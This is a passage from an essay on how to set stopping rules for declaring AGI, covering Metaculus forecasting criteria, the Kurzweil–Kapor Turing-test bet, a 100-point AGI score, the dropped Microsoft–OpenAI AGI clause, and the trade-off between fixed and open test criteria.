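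The rule also applies only to machines. A machine could keep devising tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as remembering a million digits, and nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that it would be unfair for a dolphin to blame us for our poor skills in its environment. This asymmetry doesn't matter much if AGI just means matching people at whatever people can do, which is how ARC Prize defines it. But if somebody uses the rule to decide whether a machine is intelligent at all, a very capable machine with a few odd weaknesses might never pass.

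### A forecasting question and a bet

Forecasters have to write stopping rules, since otherwise nobody could score them. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, has run a question for years on when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
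- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd pronoun puzzles;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

This is a proper stopping rule. Metaculus fixed the tests in advance, its staff decide whether a system has met them, and the question can resolve "yes". But the list has become badly dated. The Loebner Prize stopped running after 2019, and by 2022 the people behind the Winograd puzzles had concluded that solving them isn't a good stand-in for common sense. A system could also be able to pass all four tests for years without anyone finding out, because no company has much reason to run them all on one model. Metaculus has a harder question about a "general" system, which adds a two-hour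 Turing test and requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, but any fixed list will probably date in the same way.

The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor also has a deadline. In 2002 they each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms, three judges each interview three people and one machine for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. A committee with one member from each side and one from the foundation that hosts the bet picks the judges.

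If no machine has passed by the deadline, Kapor wins, so the bet will be settled either way. It is less clear what anyone else should conclude, partly because three judges are very few. If they couldn't tell the machine from the people and each guessed at random which of the four was the machine, at least two of them would be right about 16% of the time. And a win for Kapor would show that no machine had passed this test by 2029, but the reason might only be that nobody had organised it properly. Still, the two sides agreed on a procedure despite disagreeing completely about machines, which most participants in this argument have not done.

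### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that sorts human mental abilities into broad groups. They test ten of these groups, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, each worth up to 10 points. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%.

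The ten abilities come from an older theory about people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts this as an advantage of the definition, because nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing how a system has done. But the paper also points out that somebody later chose, with AI in mind, how to adapt the tests to machines, weight them and certify the results. It adds that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

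The total depends heavily on how the scores are weighted and averaged. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on processing speed and nothing on storing long-term memories. It would still earn nine points for speed, though it can't retain anything new from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average for a similar reason. If we multiplied GPT-5's ten scores together and took the tenth root, another common way to average, the single zero would lower its total from 57% to 0%.

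Requiring a score of 100% as a stopping rule has the same fault as requiring a perfect score on 500 tasks. A deaf professor would lose points for auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. With a lower pass mark, such as 90%, she would pass, but so would a machine with no long-term memory. People would then argue about which 10% of the score a mind could miss and still count as generally intelligent.

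### The clause that Microsoft and OpenAI dropped

OpenAI and Microsoft had tried another rule before their contract included an expert panel. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had once agreed to define AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could produce about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but a company can make $100 billion from ordinary software.

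The panel replaced that rule in October 2025 and lasted six months, until the companies amended the contract again on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, as OpenAI (2026) describes them, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone.

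OpenAI and Microsoft tried using a profit figure and then a panel to decide when AGI had been reached, and finally replaced both with fixed dates. OpenAI presents the new terms as offering more certainty, and it is hard to see how a clause about AGI could have offered that. The companies may have had other reasons for the change, since OpenAI also wanted to sell through rival cloud providers.

### Fixed tests and open ones

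All of these proposals face the same dilemma. Someone may meet a fixed criterion by a narrow method, but if people leave the criterion open to rule out such methods as they appear, they never have to reach a verdict.

Second Thoughts has a good example of a fixed criterion going wrong. Suppose the milestone is the first book written by a computer. The program Racter met it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of odd sentences about jackals and crows that was only interesting because a computer had produced it. A more recent example comes from the ARC games, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% when researchers gave it a harness they had built by hand for a game they knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

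The same essay shows how an open criterion can fail without anyone meaning it to. Its author liked the idea of measuring the share of open requests on software projects that an AI could handle. But once AI can handle a kind of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving the ones it can't handle, so the share would stay near zero however good AI became. Job descriptions have the same problem, because employers will rewrite them around whatever machines still do badly. After reviewing his own list of milestones, the author thought only two had none of these flaws: doing extremely well in the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

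Testers can partly solve this problem by fixing the procedure and hiding the tasks. They can announce the kind of task, the number of tasks and the pass mark, then draw the actual tasks at random from a sealed set after the developers have finished work. ARC Prize does some of this by keeping its test games private, which would have made the hand-built harness fail. Developers can still tailor their systems to the announced kind of task, so the result shouldn't be taken to apply beyond that kind.

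### Lowering the bar

Leaving the question open helps enthusiasts as well as sceptics. Someone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived can wait for a definition that current machines already meet. Suppose 20 definitions are in circulation and a machine that isn't generally intelligent has a one-in-ten chance of meeting each. If the chances are independent, it has an 88% chance of meeting at least one. The real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an enthusiast who can choose among them has much the same advantage as a critic who can keep choosing tests.

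According to Semafor, shortly before ARC-AGI-3 came out, both Nvidia's chief executive and Mark Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term "AGI", said that AGI was already here. Every leading model scored below 1% on the benchmark's games at the time. The low scores alone don't show that either man had lowered his standard, because he might have held an easy one all along. Gubrud's claim can be checked against his 1997 definition, which required systems that could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. It is doubtful that anything available in March 2026 could do that. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies buy, which is a reason to ask its chief executive for his definition, but not to assume that he is wrong.

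A company can also lower the standard in smaller ways, by choosing which of two scores to announce or by scoring its own models. The Next Web reports that Fortune found five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra had changed after publication. The model's stated hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. These may well have been honest mistakes, but a stopping rule needs someone other than the company to report the result.

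### Committing, grading or giving up the question

The most direct response is for critics to commit in advance to what they would conclude from a pass or a fail, and to name the test, the conditions, the pass mark and the judge. They should also list what would invalidate the result, such as leaked answers.

Critics risk committing to the wrong thing, as Levesque did with his claim about what solving his pronoun puzzles would prove. It would have been safer to promise less. He could have written, "If it passes, I will stop saying that machines can't use common sense to work out pronouns," and kept that promise without embarrassment. A critic's promise also binds only that critic. When a machine meets one person's criterion, someone else with a stricter one can carry on objecting, and no one has the authority to stop them.

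Another reply is to give up on a verdict and publish a profile, with a separate score for each ability. Hendrycks and his colleagues have already done most of this work. Their ten scores are more informative than the total, because they show that GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, while the total shows only that it got 57%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason to leave out the total. They say that if one model of intelligence gives a system a level of 3.56, there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives it a very different level. A profile needs no stopping rule, because a tester can add a new ability without taking back anything about the old ones, but people will still add up the scores and argue about the total.

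The last option is to drop the single question, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, and ask several smaller ones that can each be settled. Turing tried this in 1950 when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a game, although his readers kept treating the game as a test of thinking. Most practical questions can be answered without answering the general one. An employer wants to know whether a system can keep a firm's accounts for a year without supervision, and a mathematician wants to know whether a proof is correct. Anyone who asks the employer's question should write down what the job involves before the machines arrive, then test them against that description, even if no human bookkeeper still works that way by the time a machine passes.
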